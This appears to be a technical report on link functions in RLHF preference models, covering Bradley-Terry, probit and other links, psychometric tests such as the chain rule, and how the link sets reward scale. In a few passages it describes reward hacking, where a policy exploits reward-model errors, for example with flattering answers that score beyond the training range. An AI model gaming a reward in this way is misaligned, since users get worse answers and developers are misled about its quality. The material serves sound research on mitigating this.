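# Link functions in preference models and their behaviour at extreme reward

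## From human comparisons to a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer, but cannot write down a rule for it. In the standard form, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any output a numerical score, and the original system then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. It later became a standard part of making chatbots. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one of several training stages, the one that handles style and preferences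 too subtle to quantify directly.

The link function relates people's choices between outputs to reward scores. It is an increasing curve, written F, that takes the difference between two outputs' scores and gives the probability that a person prefers the first output to the second. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry model, but the procedure doesn't require it. Other curves fit ordinary comparisons about equally well and differ from it mainly where people are close to unanimous. This difference can affect how the finished system behaves.

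### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a user asks a language model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. The model produces two responses. Response 1 describes sunlight as a mix of colours, with the air bouncing the blue part around. Response 2 is a correct paragraph on the physics of scattering, with a formula. A labeller reads both and picks Response 1. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make one item of preference data.

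A comparison records very little about the responses. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be right, only better than the other one. Some early projects had labellers rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but developers still reduced the answer to a binary choice before training. Christiano and colleagues let people call two video clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case they discarded the pair. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because in some tasks people found comparisons easier to give and the results were just as useful. In many popular open datasets, a strong language model does the judging instead of a human, and the mathematics is the same.

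People also disagree about which response is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects agreement rates from two well-known language-model projects. Researchers judging summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and so did screened labellers judging answers to instructions. If every pair were equally contested, that figure would mean each person had about an 84% chance of siding with the more popular response. Real datasets presumably mix pairs that divide people almost evenly with pairs that hardly anyone would dispute. A single vote is therefore a noisy observation of a probability, and the link describes that probability. For example, if 100 labellers saw the two answers about the sky, 69 of them might choose Response 1.

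### The reward model and the link

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer on top. The model reads the prompt and one response, and the extra layer turns its internal state at the last word-piece into a single number, the score r. If Response 1 gets r1 = 1.2 and Response 2 gets r2 = 0.4, the reward difference is d = r1 − r2 = 0.8. The logistic curve, σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), turns 0.8 into 0.69, which matches the imagined poll. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the estimated chance that one beats the other.

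Kaufmann and colleagues ask two things of a link, that it be increasing and that it be symmetric. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, add limits at the two ends, and smoothness. The usual list is then:

- F increases with d, so a larger lead in score means a larger share of the votes.
- F(d) + F(−d) = 1, so that the two responses' chances add up to one whichever is named first. It follows that F(0) = 1/2.
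- F(d) approaches 1 as d grows without limit, and 0 as d falls without limit.

Since F depends only on the difference between two scores, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Nor does adding a different constant for each prompt, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to a fixed mean and spread before training on them.

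The standard explanation for such a curve is that each response has a fixed value, its reward, but a person choosing between responses perceives that value with some random error. The person picks Response 1 when r1 + e1 is greater than r2 + e2, which is the same as e2 − e1 being less than d. The link gives the probability of this for each d, so it is the cumulative distribution function of e2 − e1. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, presents the model in this form and interprets the errors as individual variation around a common average valuation. In this model, choosing a link means choosing a distribution for the errors. Errors from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) give the logistic link, and normal errors give the probit link.

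The score doesn't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from strong disagreement. The link function turns a 69% vote into the same reward difference d whether it comes from 100 people who all lean mildly towards Response 1, or from 69 who strongly prefer it and 31 who strongly prefer the other.

### The loss

Training adjusts the reward model until the votes in the dataset are as probable as possible under the link. In practice it minimises, over all pairs, the average of

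−log F(d), where d = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

With d = 0.8 and the logistic link, the loss for a vote for Response 1 is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. A vote for Response 2 reverses the sign of d, so the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. The loss is larger for votes to which the model assigned a lower probability. Lambert notes that maximising the average log probability of the votes corresponds to maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of fitting a model to data, while maximising their average probability is a different problem.

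For the whole imagined poll, the loss is −69 log F(d) − 31 log(1 − F(d)). Setting its slope to zero gives F(d) = 0.69. The fitted difference d is the value the link assigns to a 69% vote, which is 0.80 for the logistic curve and about 0.50 for the cumulative normal curve. Most of that gap comes from the curves' different units. No change of units removes it entirely across the whole range of vote shares, and the remaining difference is largest near 0 and 1.

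Real datasets seldom have 100 votes on a pair, and often have only one. The reward model makes up for this by pooling what it learns across pairs. Because a single network scores every response, what it learns from one explanation for a child affects its score for the next. Developers can test whether the resulting scores behave like probabilities. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a test that compared the reward model's accuracy at each size of score difference with the logistic curve. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness followed the curve very closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with it somewhat more often than its scores implied. The paper treats the scores as faithful to human choice probabilities, at least for responses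 like those in the training data.

### From the score to the policy

The last stage trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and is written π: a probability for each possible response to a prompt. The aim is a high expected reward, less a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which this stage starts. For a given prompt the policy maximises

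E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, and the strength β sets the price. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list its purposes as keeping the responses varied, keeping the problem mathematically well behaved, and preventing reward hacking, in which a policy gains learned reward by exploiting the errors in it.

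This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

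The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Reinforcement learning only approaches π*, through sampled responses and small updates. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) solves the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

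Taking two responses and dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π*(y1)/π*(y2) = [π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)] · exp(d/β).

This is the same d that the link function turned into a probability. With β = 1, a difference of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the child-friendly answer against the technical one by 2.2. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by nearly 3,000. This multiplier grows exponentially with d and has no upper limit, whereas the link's probability never exceeds 1. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one that people prefer to a reference answer 99% of the time and another that they prefer to it 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model their scores differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 the optimal policy raises the odds of the second against the first tenfold. If the reference answer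 was already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses.

### Two meanings of "extreme"

Discussions of extreme reward run together a property of the comparisons and a property of the scores.

A comparison is extreme when nearly everyone would answer it the same way, so the probability of a given answer is close to 0 or 1. This report calls such comparisons near-unanimous; Xu and Kankanhalli call the preferences dominant. These pairs matter because the votes barely constrain the size of d, so the shape of the link has to determine it. A poll of 100 people produces no dissent about nine times in ten on a 99.9% pair, and more than a third of the time on a 99% pair. Even 100 votes are therefore a poor guide to which pair is which, although the logistic link assigns them values of d that are 2.3 units of reward apart.

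A score is extreme when it lies outside the range that the reward model gave to the responses in its training data. Such scores arise during policy training, as the policy generates new text and shifts towards whatever scores well. An answer about the sky that congratulates the child in every sentence might score 9, when no response in the dataset scored above 3. No human voted on these new responses, so a good fit to the comparisons is no evidence that their scores are right. Wang and colleagues describe the danger as optimising the reward model outside the range of its validity. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that very large rewards can fail to reflect the real quality of the response.

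A near-unanimous comparison can occur without an extremely high score, and vice versa. People would almost all prefer Response 1 to a page of random characters, which is a comparison between an ordinary score and a very low one. The congratulatory answer has an extreme score, yet people might split evenly between it and Response 1. The two are still connected, because near-unanimous pairs help determine how steeply the scores rise at the edge of the data, and the reward model extrapolates from there.

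### Three meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded" is just as ambiguous, and the remedies that go by that name act at different points in the process.

A capped link keeps its probabilities between a floor above 0 and a ceiling below 1. Christiano and colleagues used one from the start. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward, d. This chance is called the lapse rate, ε. With ε = 0.1, the predicted probability is 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(d), which stays between 0.05 and 0.95, though the scores can still grow without limit. The cap allows a lone dissenting vote to be explained as a slip, when it would otherwise be strong evidence against a large d.

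Other links have no such ceiling but reach certainty at a finite reward difference. The linear link, F(d) = (1 + d)/2 for d between −1 and 1, gives a probability of exactly 1 at d = 1 and stays there for larger d. A pair with unanimous votes is therefore fitted perfectly at d = 1, and a larger difference doesn't improve the fit. But a single contrary vote has probability zero when d is 1 or more, so its loss is infinite.

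Squashing the reward does not change the link function. Developers train the reward model in the ordinary way, then use a reward transformation to compress its score before the policy trains on it. Fu and colleagues use σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response, so the policy's reward always lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use log σ(r − r_ref), which has an upper bound of 0 but no lower bound. In their example of the 99% and 99.9% responses, this reduces the tenfold shift in the odds to a shift of about 1%. Both transformations change what the policy gains from a high score without changing the reward model's fit to the human comparisons, though they are easy to mistake for a choice of link because their formulas contain the logistic curve.

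## The logistic, probit and other link functions, and how to tell them apart

Choosing a link means choosing a distribution for e2 − e1, the difference between the errors a person makes in judging two responses. Psychologists and statisticians derived the best-known links in the twentieth century. They also found how to tell these links apart using three responses instead of two, without knowing the rewards.

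### Normal errors and Thurstone's model

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his theory of comparative judgment in 1927. In his account, each object produces a momentary impression on an internal scale, and a person comparing two objects picks the one with the stronger impression. Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow a normal distribution. He worked through five cases with increasingly strict assumptions. In the last, Case V, every object has the same variance and every pair of objects has the same correlation.

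The difference between two independent normal errors, each with variance s², is also normal, with variance 2s². The probability that e2 − e1 is less than d is therefore Φ(d/(s√2)), and measuring reward in units of s√2 gives the probit link, Φ(d). Correlation between the errors changes only the unit. For example, if a tired labeller underrates both explanations of the blue sky by the same small amount, the subtraction removes that error.

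Thurstone treated the normal distribution as provisional. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him: "Triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried." Thurstone wanted researchers to check which distribution left the smallest gap between predicted and observed judgements. In the meantime, he used the normal curve because its results agreed closely with his data.

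### Gumbel errors and the Bradley-Terry model

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the Bradley-Terry model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, each item has a positive strength v, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability v1/(v1 + v2), so an item three times as strong as its opponent wins three-quarters of the time. Substituting v = exp(r) turns this ratio into 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))), which is the logistic link.

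Holman and Marley later found errors that produce this link, in a result that Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose the error on Response 1 happens to be x. Response 1 then wins if e2 is less than x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − d)). Averaging over all values of x, with the substitution t = exp(−x), gives

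∫₀^∞ exp(−t · (1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

The same model can be described as a race in which each response arrives after a random, exponentially distributed waiting time and the person picks the first to arrive. Stronger responses tend to arrive sooner. The negative logarithm of a response's waiting time equals its reward plus a Gumbel error.

### Linear and Cauchy links

The linear link follows if e2 − e1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The probability that this difference is less than d is the fraction of that interval to the left of d, which is (1 + d)/2.

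This assumption has to be about the difference, because the difference between two independent errors from the same distribution can't be uniform. If each error is uniform, for example, the difference has a triangular density that peaks at zero. The general proof uses the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(ite) for a random quantity e. The characteristic function of the difference is the squared magnitude of the characteristic function of one error, so it is never negative. For the uniform distribution on (−1, 1), the characteristic function is sin(t)/t, which is negative when t lies between π and 2π. The linear link would suit a person who perceives the gap between two responses directly and makes a single error about it.

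Cauchy errors have such heavy tails that they have no mean or variance. When one independent Cauchy error is subtracted from another, their scales add, so two errors of scale 1/2 have a difference of scale 1. The cumulative distribution function of that difference is the Cauchy link, 1/2 + arctan(d)/π. At d = 10, this link gives a 3.2% chance that a person prefers the worse response, compared with about one chance in 22,000 under the logistic link.

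*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) lists the linear, Cauchy, Weibull and complementary log-log models as alternatives that researchers have studied for specific applications.

### Luce's choice axiom and Yellott's result

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the logistic link without assuming anything about errors. His choice axiom concerns what happens when some options disappear from a menu. If T is the full menu and S a smaller menu drawn from it, the axiom requires

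P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over all k in S).

Suppose people choosing among three explanations of the blue sky pick A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio between A and B stays at 5 to 3 whatever other options are available, so if C is removed, A should get 50/80, or 62.5%. The axiom holds exactly when each option has a strength v and is chosen with probability proportional to v. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

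Luce's axiom restricts observable choices, while Thurstone's theory describes an unobservable process. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that, for pairs, a model of Thurstone's type with independent errors from one distribution agrees with the axiom exactly when e2 − e1 follows a logistic distribution. Normal errors don't meet this condition, so Case V is a different model from Luce's. The practical difference is small, however. In a table in Luce's 1959 book, the two models' predictions for pairs are almost identical.

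Yellott then worked out which errors make the two theories coincide. For pairs, Gumbel errors are enough but not necessary, because in 1964 Laha had constructed another distribution whose differences are also logistic. Its formula fills a page, and Yellott thought nobody would base a theory of choice on it. Once people also choose among three options, only Gumbel errors satisfy the axiom. Independent errors can produce the probit link only if they are normal, which follows from a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936. Yellott also conjectured that three-way choices would always identify the error distribution, but later published a counterexample, which doesn't affect the result for Gumbel errors.

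The Gumbel distribution also follows from a weaker requirement than Luce's. Yellott imagined offering someone either one serving each of coffee, tea and milk, or k identical servings of each. The chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases, and in a model of Thurstone's type only Gumbel errors guarantee this. Any such model gives an implausible result when just one drink is duplicated. If coffee and tea are equally attractive, adding a second cup of coffee raises coffee's total share from a half to two-thirds, although the person has gained no new kind of drink.

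These results imply that the pairwise votes used to train reward models can show at most the shape of the link function. Even a perfect logistic fit would not establish that labellers' errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

### The chain rule

A single pair can't reveal the link, because every link can match any share of the votes short of unanimity by choosing a suitable d. With three responses, the links make different predictions. Reward differences add up, so r1 − r3 = (r1 − r2) + (r2 − r3). The inverse link F⁻¹ converts a vote share back into a reward difference, which gives the chain rule:

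p13 = F(F⁻¹(p12) + F⁻¹(p23)).

The rule contains only vote shares. Changing the unit of reward doesn't affect it, since the change in F cancels the change in F⁻¹. For the logistic link, the rule multiplies the odds. If A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 9 to 1, then A beats C with odds of 81 to 1.

Yellott proved that the chain rule contains all the information pairwise votes can give about the link. He treated two theories as equivalent for a kind of experiment if no possible result would let researchers reject one and keep the other, a standard definition for which he cites Burke and Zinnes's *A paired comparison of pair comparisons* (1965) among others. Suppose links F and G give the same p13 for every p12 and p23. Let h be the function that converts a reward difference under F into the one that gives the same probability under G. Then h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y) for all x and y, and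 the only continuous functions with this property have the form h(x) = ax, so F and G are the same curve in different units.

The table gives the predicted share for A over C when A beats B and B beats C by the same margin.

| A over B, and B over C | Logistic | Probit | Cauchy | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 80.8% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 88.9% | none |
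| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 94.9% | none |
| 95% | 99.7% | 99.95% | 97.5% | none |

Doubling a reward difference that gives a 60% preference leads to nearly the same prediction under all four links, but the predictions separate at higher starting shares. Starting from 90%, the Cauchy link roughly halves the share of dissenting votes, from 10% to 5.1%. The logistic link squares the odds, which reduces dissent to 1.2%, and the probit link reduces it to 0.5%. The linear link's formula exceeds 1 whenever the starting share is above 75%. At 90% it gives (1 + 1.6)/2 = 1.3, which is not a probability, and capping the curve at 1 turns this into a prediction of certainty.

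Distinguishing the Cauchy link from the logistic takes fairly few votes, but distinguishing the probit from the logistic takes many more. If researchers know that the first two shares are exactly 90% and test the logistic prediction at the 5% level, about 100 votes on A against C give them an 80% chance of rejecting it when the true link is Cauchy. When the true link is probit, they need roughly 1,500 votes, of which the logistic link predicts about 19 for C and the probit link about 8. In practice they would also have to estimate the first two shares, which raises the total for the probit case to about 6,200 votes, divided equally among the three pairs.

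Less lopsided pairs make the links harder to tell apart. At 70% the gap between the logistic and probit predictions is 0.8 percentage points, slightly larger than the 0.7 points at 90%. But vote shares near 85% vary much more from sample to sample than shares near 99%, so the same test needs about 16,000 votes on A against C. Near-unanimous comparisons are therefore the most informative for choosing between these links, but also the most vulnerable to careless answers. With a lapse rate of about 1.6%, people who follow the probit link would produce the logistic figure of 98.8%.

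The test also assumes that one scale of reward explains everyone's choices. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no link of this kind fits. Milder failures could come from people weighing different qualities in different pairs, such as clarity in one and accuracy in another. A failed prediction may therefore mean that the link is wrong, that the single scale is wrong, or both.

### What psychometricians found

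Most early comparisons were inconclusive. Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, summarised several experiments that fitted Thurstone's and Luce's models to the same data. With large samples, both fitted about equally well. Their predictions generally differed by less than one percentage point, and Bower estimated that accepting one and rejecting the other would take thousands of observations on every pair. The vote counts above are of the same order.

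Bower also collected four chain-rule tests. P. T. Young had let rats choose between sugar, wheat and casein in a T-shaped maze. Bower ran three groups of rats in similar mazes, each choosing between two of three rewards: six, four or two food pellets. W. K. Estes had asked students which of two colour combinations they preferred for a car, and Bower repeated this with 170 people. He tested only the logistic version of the rule. The results below come from applying all four links to his published percentages.

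| Experiment | The two known shares | Logistic | Probit | Cauchy | Linear | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, rats, foods | 55%, 70% | 74.0% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Estes, students, car colours | 71%, 73% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 94.0% | 89% |
| Bower, students, car colours | 65%, 55% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 71% |
| Bower, rats, pellets | 99.2%, 4.0% | 83.8% | 74.5% | 99.0% | 53.2% | 83.3% |

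In Young's experiment and in Bower's with students, the links' predictions differ by at most two percentage points. With 170 people, chance alone moves a share of 71% by about 3.5 points either way, so the result can't distinguish between the links. The figures from Estes are some evidence against the linear and Cauchy links, but the logistic and probit predictions for them differ by less than a point.

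Only the pellet experiment separates the links clearly, and the logistic prediction comes within half a point of the observed share. This match is weaker support for the logistic than it appears. The rats chose six pellets over two 99.2% of the time and two over four 4.0% of the time. The rule predicts the choice between six and four by subtracting one large reward difference from another, so the result is extremely sensitive to the 0.8% of choices that favoured two pellets over six. If the true rate had been 0.4%, the probit prediction would be 81.6%, close to the observed 83.3%, and the logistic prediction would be too high at 91.2%. Bower gives no count of the choices behind these percentages. The experiment shows that a chain with a near-unanimous pair can be used to identify the link, if someone measures that pair precisely.

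With more than three items, researchers can check many chains at once using the goodness-of-fit test for Case V that Mosteller (1951) developed in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*. A set of k items has k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k − 1 independent reward differences, so (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 vote shares remain as checks on the model. Three items give one check, the chain rule, and ten give 36. The test converts observed and fitted shares to angles, which makes sampling error roughly equal across the scale, and sums the squared differences between the observed and fitted angles.

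Later comparisons with other curves also failed to separate the models. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed that each option has a threshold and that an animal chooses when its fluctuating level of excitation passes one. Yellott showed that, for pairs, this model is equivalent to a Thurstone model with exponential errors. For shares above a half, its chain rule is p13 = 1 − 2(1 − p12)(1 − p23), so two 90% preferences imply one of 98.0%. Dawkins had published a large set of pairwise data, which his model, Thurstone's and Luce's all fitted very well. Hamilton and colleagues likewise conclude that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar, citing a 1967 paper by Chambers and Cox and Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992).

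Experiments with larger menus test Luce's axiom more directly, but they don't compare logistic and probit links for pairs. In Bower's car-colour survey, the average ratio between two options' shares was 2.15 when people chose between two options, 2.21 with three and 2.19 with four, close to the constant ratio that the axiom requires. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) reports an experiment in which two undergraduates sorted sounds into eight categories of loudness. A Thurstone model with logistic noise fitted their answers, but Luce's choice model departed from them substantially, especially when the payoffs favoured some answers. A logistic curve can therefore describe people's judgements in a task where Luce's wider theory fails.

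### How the logistic link became the default

The data rarely distinguished between the links, so researchers often chose one for convenience. Bower favoured the ratio rule because it was easier to work with and followed from a single assumption about choice. Hamilton and colleagues open their survey with a conference at which someone asked the lead author why he would use Bradley-Terry instead of Thurstone's model. His vague answer about analytic niceness and simplicity did not convince the questioner.

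The mathematical advantages are real. With the logistic link, each item's total number of wins contains all the information about its strength, given a fixed list of comparisons. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that this property can itself serve as the starting point for the model. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, so the relative probability of the two records can't depend on the strengths. When all strengths are equal, the records are equally probable, and they must therefore be equally probable always. That condition is

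p12 · p23 · p31 = p21 · p32 · p13,

which rearranges into the multiplication of odds. The logistic link also extends easily to choices among several responses, where each one's probability is its strength divided by the total. Bower considered the difficulties of extending Thurstone's model in this way formidable at the time.

The logistic curve was already in common use in several fields by the time of RLHF. Alos-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes Luce's rule, and that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists routinely use the same rule under the name softmax. Training a reward model with the logistic link is an ordinary binary classification problem, for which machine-learning engineers already had the loss function and the software. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic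 Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as a standard component of reward models that output a single score. It also credits the loss with producing steep rewards that help reinforcement learning, though this is an argument about optimisation and has no bearing on how people judge.

Arguments from the behaviour of the people choosing are harder to find. Zhang and Ying write that the Bradley-Terry and probit models are often the most accurate when the options are close in value, but they offer no rater data for this, and their claim wouldn't distinguish the two models anyway. Bower did argue from behaviour, but in rats, which looked back and forth between the two arms of a maze before entering one. He modelled this as a random walk in which the rat turns to one side at random, then either enters that arm, with probability P1 for arm 1 and P2 for arm 2, or looks again.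 If both sides are equally likely to catch its attention, the chance of choosing arm 1 is P1/(P1 + P2). The model accurately predicted the number of switches in two groups of 15 rats. It is an open question whether a labeller reading two long answers does anything similar.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that human raters sometimes answer at random, whatever the reward difference. That assumption gave them a reason to modify the logistic curve, but it isn't evidence for the curve. In the calibration test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people's agreement with the helpfulness model closely followed the logistic curve. This fit doesn't by itself favour the logistic link, because the model had learned its scores through that same curve. If each response appears in only one pair, a sufficiently flexible model trained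 with the probit link could assign different scores and follow the probit curve just as closely.

Ordinary preference data is poorly suited to identifying the link function. With two responses to a prompt, Mosteller's formula gives zero checks on the link. A shared reward model connects different prompts, but a poor fit could then come from the network as easily as from the link. Accuracy benchmarks don't help much either, because they record which response scores higher, and for given scores that is the same under every increasing link. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents a method that learns a distribution of quality ratings for each response, of which fixed Gumbel-shaped scores are a special case. The method improves benchmark accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but it also changes how the model produces its scores, so the gain can't show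 that labellers depart from the logistic curve. A direct test would need at least three responses to the same prompt, with thousands of votes spread across the pairs.

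## What the link does to the reward scale

Few developers have the vote counts needed to identify the link, so they choose one and use it to convert votes into rewards. Vote shares have no reward units, so the chosen link sets the units. It also determines how far apart two responses' scores must be when nearly everyone prefers the same response.

### The zero point

Adding a separate constant b(x) to the scores for each prompt x changes neither the predicted votes nor the best policy. In the formula for π*, the constant multiplies both the numerator and the normalising sum Z by exp(b(x)/β), so this factor cancels. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how well reward models select responses across prompts, tested eighteen ways of subtracting one offset per prompt on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset. None changed the order of the responses to any prompt.

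The offset matters when someone compares scores across prompts. If an answer about the sky scores 1.2 and an answer about tax scores 3, the votes are no evidence that the tax answer is better, because no labeller compared the two. The offset the network assigns to each prompt comes from how it generalises, not from any vote. A developer who wants to reject every response below a fixed score therefore needs another source of information. *WildReward* (2026) notes that reward-model benchmarks mostly test ranking within a prompt, which doesn't guarantee comparable scores across prompts. Its own reward model learns from ordered ratings extracted from users' conversations and placed on one global scale.

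In some settings, comparisons can fix the zero point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) covers tasks in which rewards add up over a sequence of steps. A person can then compare a stretch of behaviour with an empty stretch, whose total reward is zero by definition. If people's errors follow the logistic model with a known noise level, unlimited comparisons like this determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Chatbot training has no equivalent of the empty stretch, since even a blank reply gets a score from the reward model.

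### The unit

Comparisons measure reward only relative to the size of people's errors. If every reward and the spread of the errors both double, every vote share stays the same. More generally, replacing r with a·r and the link F(d) with F(d/a) leaves all predictions unchanged for any positive a.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the same result for a model of decisions under uncertainty. In that model, a sensitivity α multiplies the utilities, so choices determine only the product of the two. The paper sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1, so α is the log-odds of choosing the best over the worst.

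Reward modelling uses the opposite convention, fixing the spread of the errors and letting the range of rewards vary. Writing the link as σ(d), with no multiplier on d, assumes that each response's error has the spread of a standard Gumbel distribution. A reward difference of 1 then means that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time. The same difference means 84% under Φ(d), 75% under the Cauchy link and 100% under the linear link, so raw scores from models trained with different links aren't comparable.

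Rescaling by a constant doesn't fully remove the difference between the two reward scales. SAS's statistical software manual, *The BCHOICE Procedure*, notes that the logistic model's errors have a variance of about 1.6, which makes its coefficients √1.6 times as large as those of a model with unit variance. But the factor grows as the preference gets stronger. The logistic value of d is 1.63 times the value under Φ(d) for a 75% preference, 1.98 times for 99% and 2.24 times for 99.9%.

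A common unit also requires the errors to be of similar size on every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, an attention multiplier sets how strongly the reward difference affects each choice, and a default gives the labeller's leaning regardless of reward. If both can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards fits any vote shares strictly between 0 and 1. Without defaults, any set of rewards in the right order still fits. For example, a 69% vote on the two explanations of the sky could come from a small reward difference and close attention, or from a large difference and little attention. More votes of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases.

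Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, allow the errors to vary between responses. Their reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and uses the normal curve for comparisons. They prove that multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes no preference probability. To recover the unit, they add two absolute judgements of each response: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ1, and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ2. If these are true with probabilities q1 and q2, then

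s = (τ2 − τ1) / (Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2)) and r = τ1 + s · Φ⁻¹(q1).

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower one 97.7% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has s = 1/(2 − 0) = 0.5 and r = 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.

The unit is now the distance between the thresholds. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues placed the thresholds at quantiles of the scores from an external reward model or a language-model judge, so the unit came from another model's scale. The calculation still depends on the link, because it uses the normal curve to turn probabilities into distances.

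*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contains a related theorem for a model that learns a separate scale for each prompt. It shows that margins known in advance, in raw reward units, can fix that scale, but only if the margins don't themselves add up like differences between scores. If they do, a change of scale can absorb them.

The spread of scores varies widely between reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a measure of occupational bias, in raw score units, of about 27 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for another model. The paper attributes such gaps to the training objectives and compares models only by which response they score higher. It calls the scale arbitrary, which is correct for ranking responses, because multiplying every score by ten preserves their order. Under the logistic link, however, the same multiplication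 changes every predicted vote share except an even split, and a reward difference of 27 corresponds to predicted odds of about 500 billion to one that people would choose the higher-scored response.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamplings of the comparisons, normalised each model's scores separately, and then averaged them. This kept a model with widely spread scores from dominating the average, but it also discarded the unit that the logistic link had supplied. Policy training needs a unit, because multiplying all rewards by *a* has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by *a*.

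### How much the last percentage point is worth

Labellers' mistakes make the distances between rewards measurable. As Skalse and colleagues point out, labellers who never erred would reveal only the order of the options. If labellers err more often on close pairs, their error rates also show how far apart the options are, but only if the model of their errors is right. Near-unanimous comparisons resemble the error-free case, so the estimated distance depends mostly on the assumed link function.

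The table gives this distance for four levels of agreement. Each entry is F⁻¹(p)/F⁻¹(0.75), so one unit is the reward difference that produces a 75% preference under that link.

| Agreement | Logistic | Probit | Linear | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.68 | 2.44 | 1.80 | 6.31 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 1.96 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 | 1.996 | 318 |

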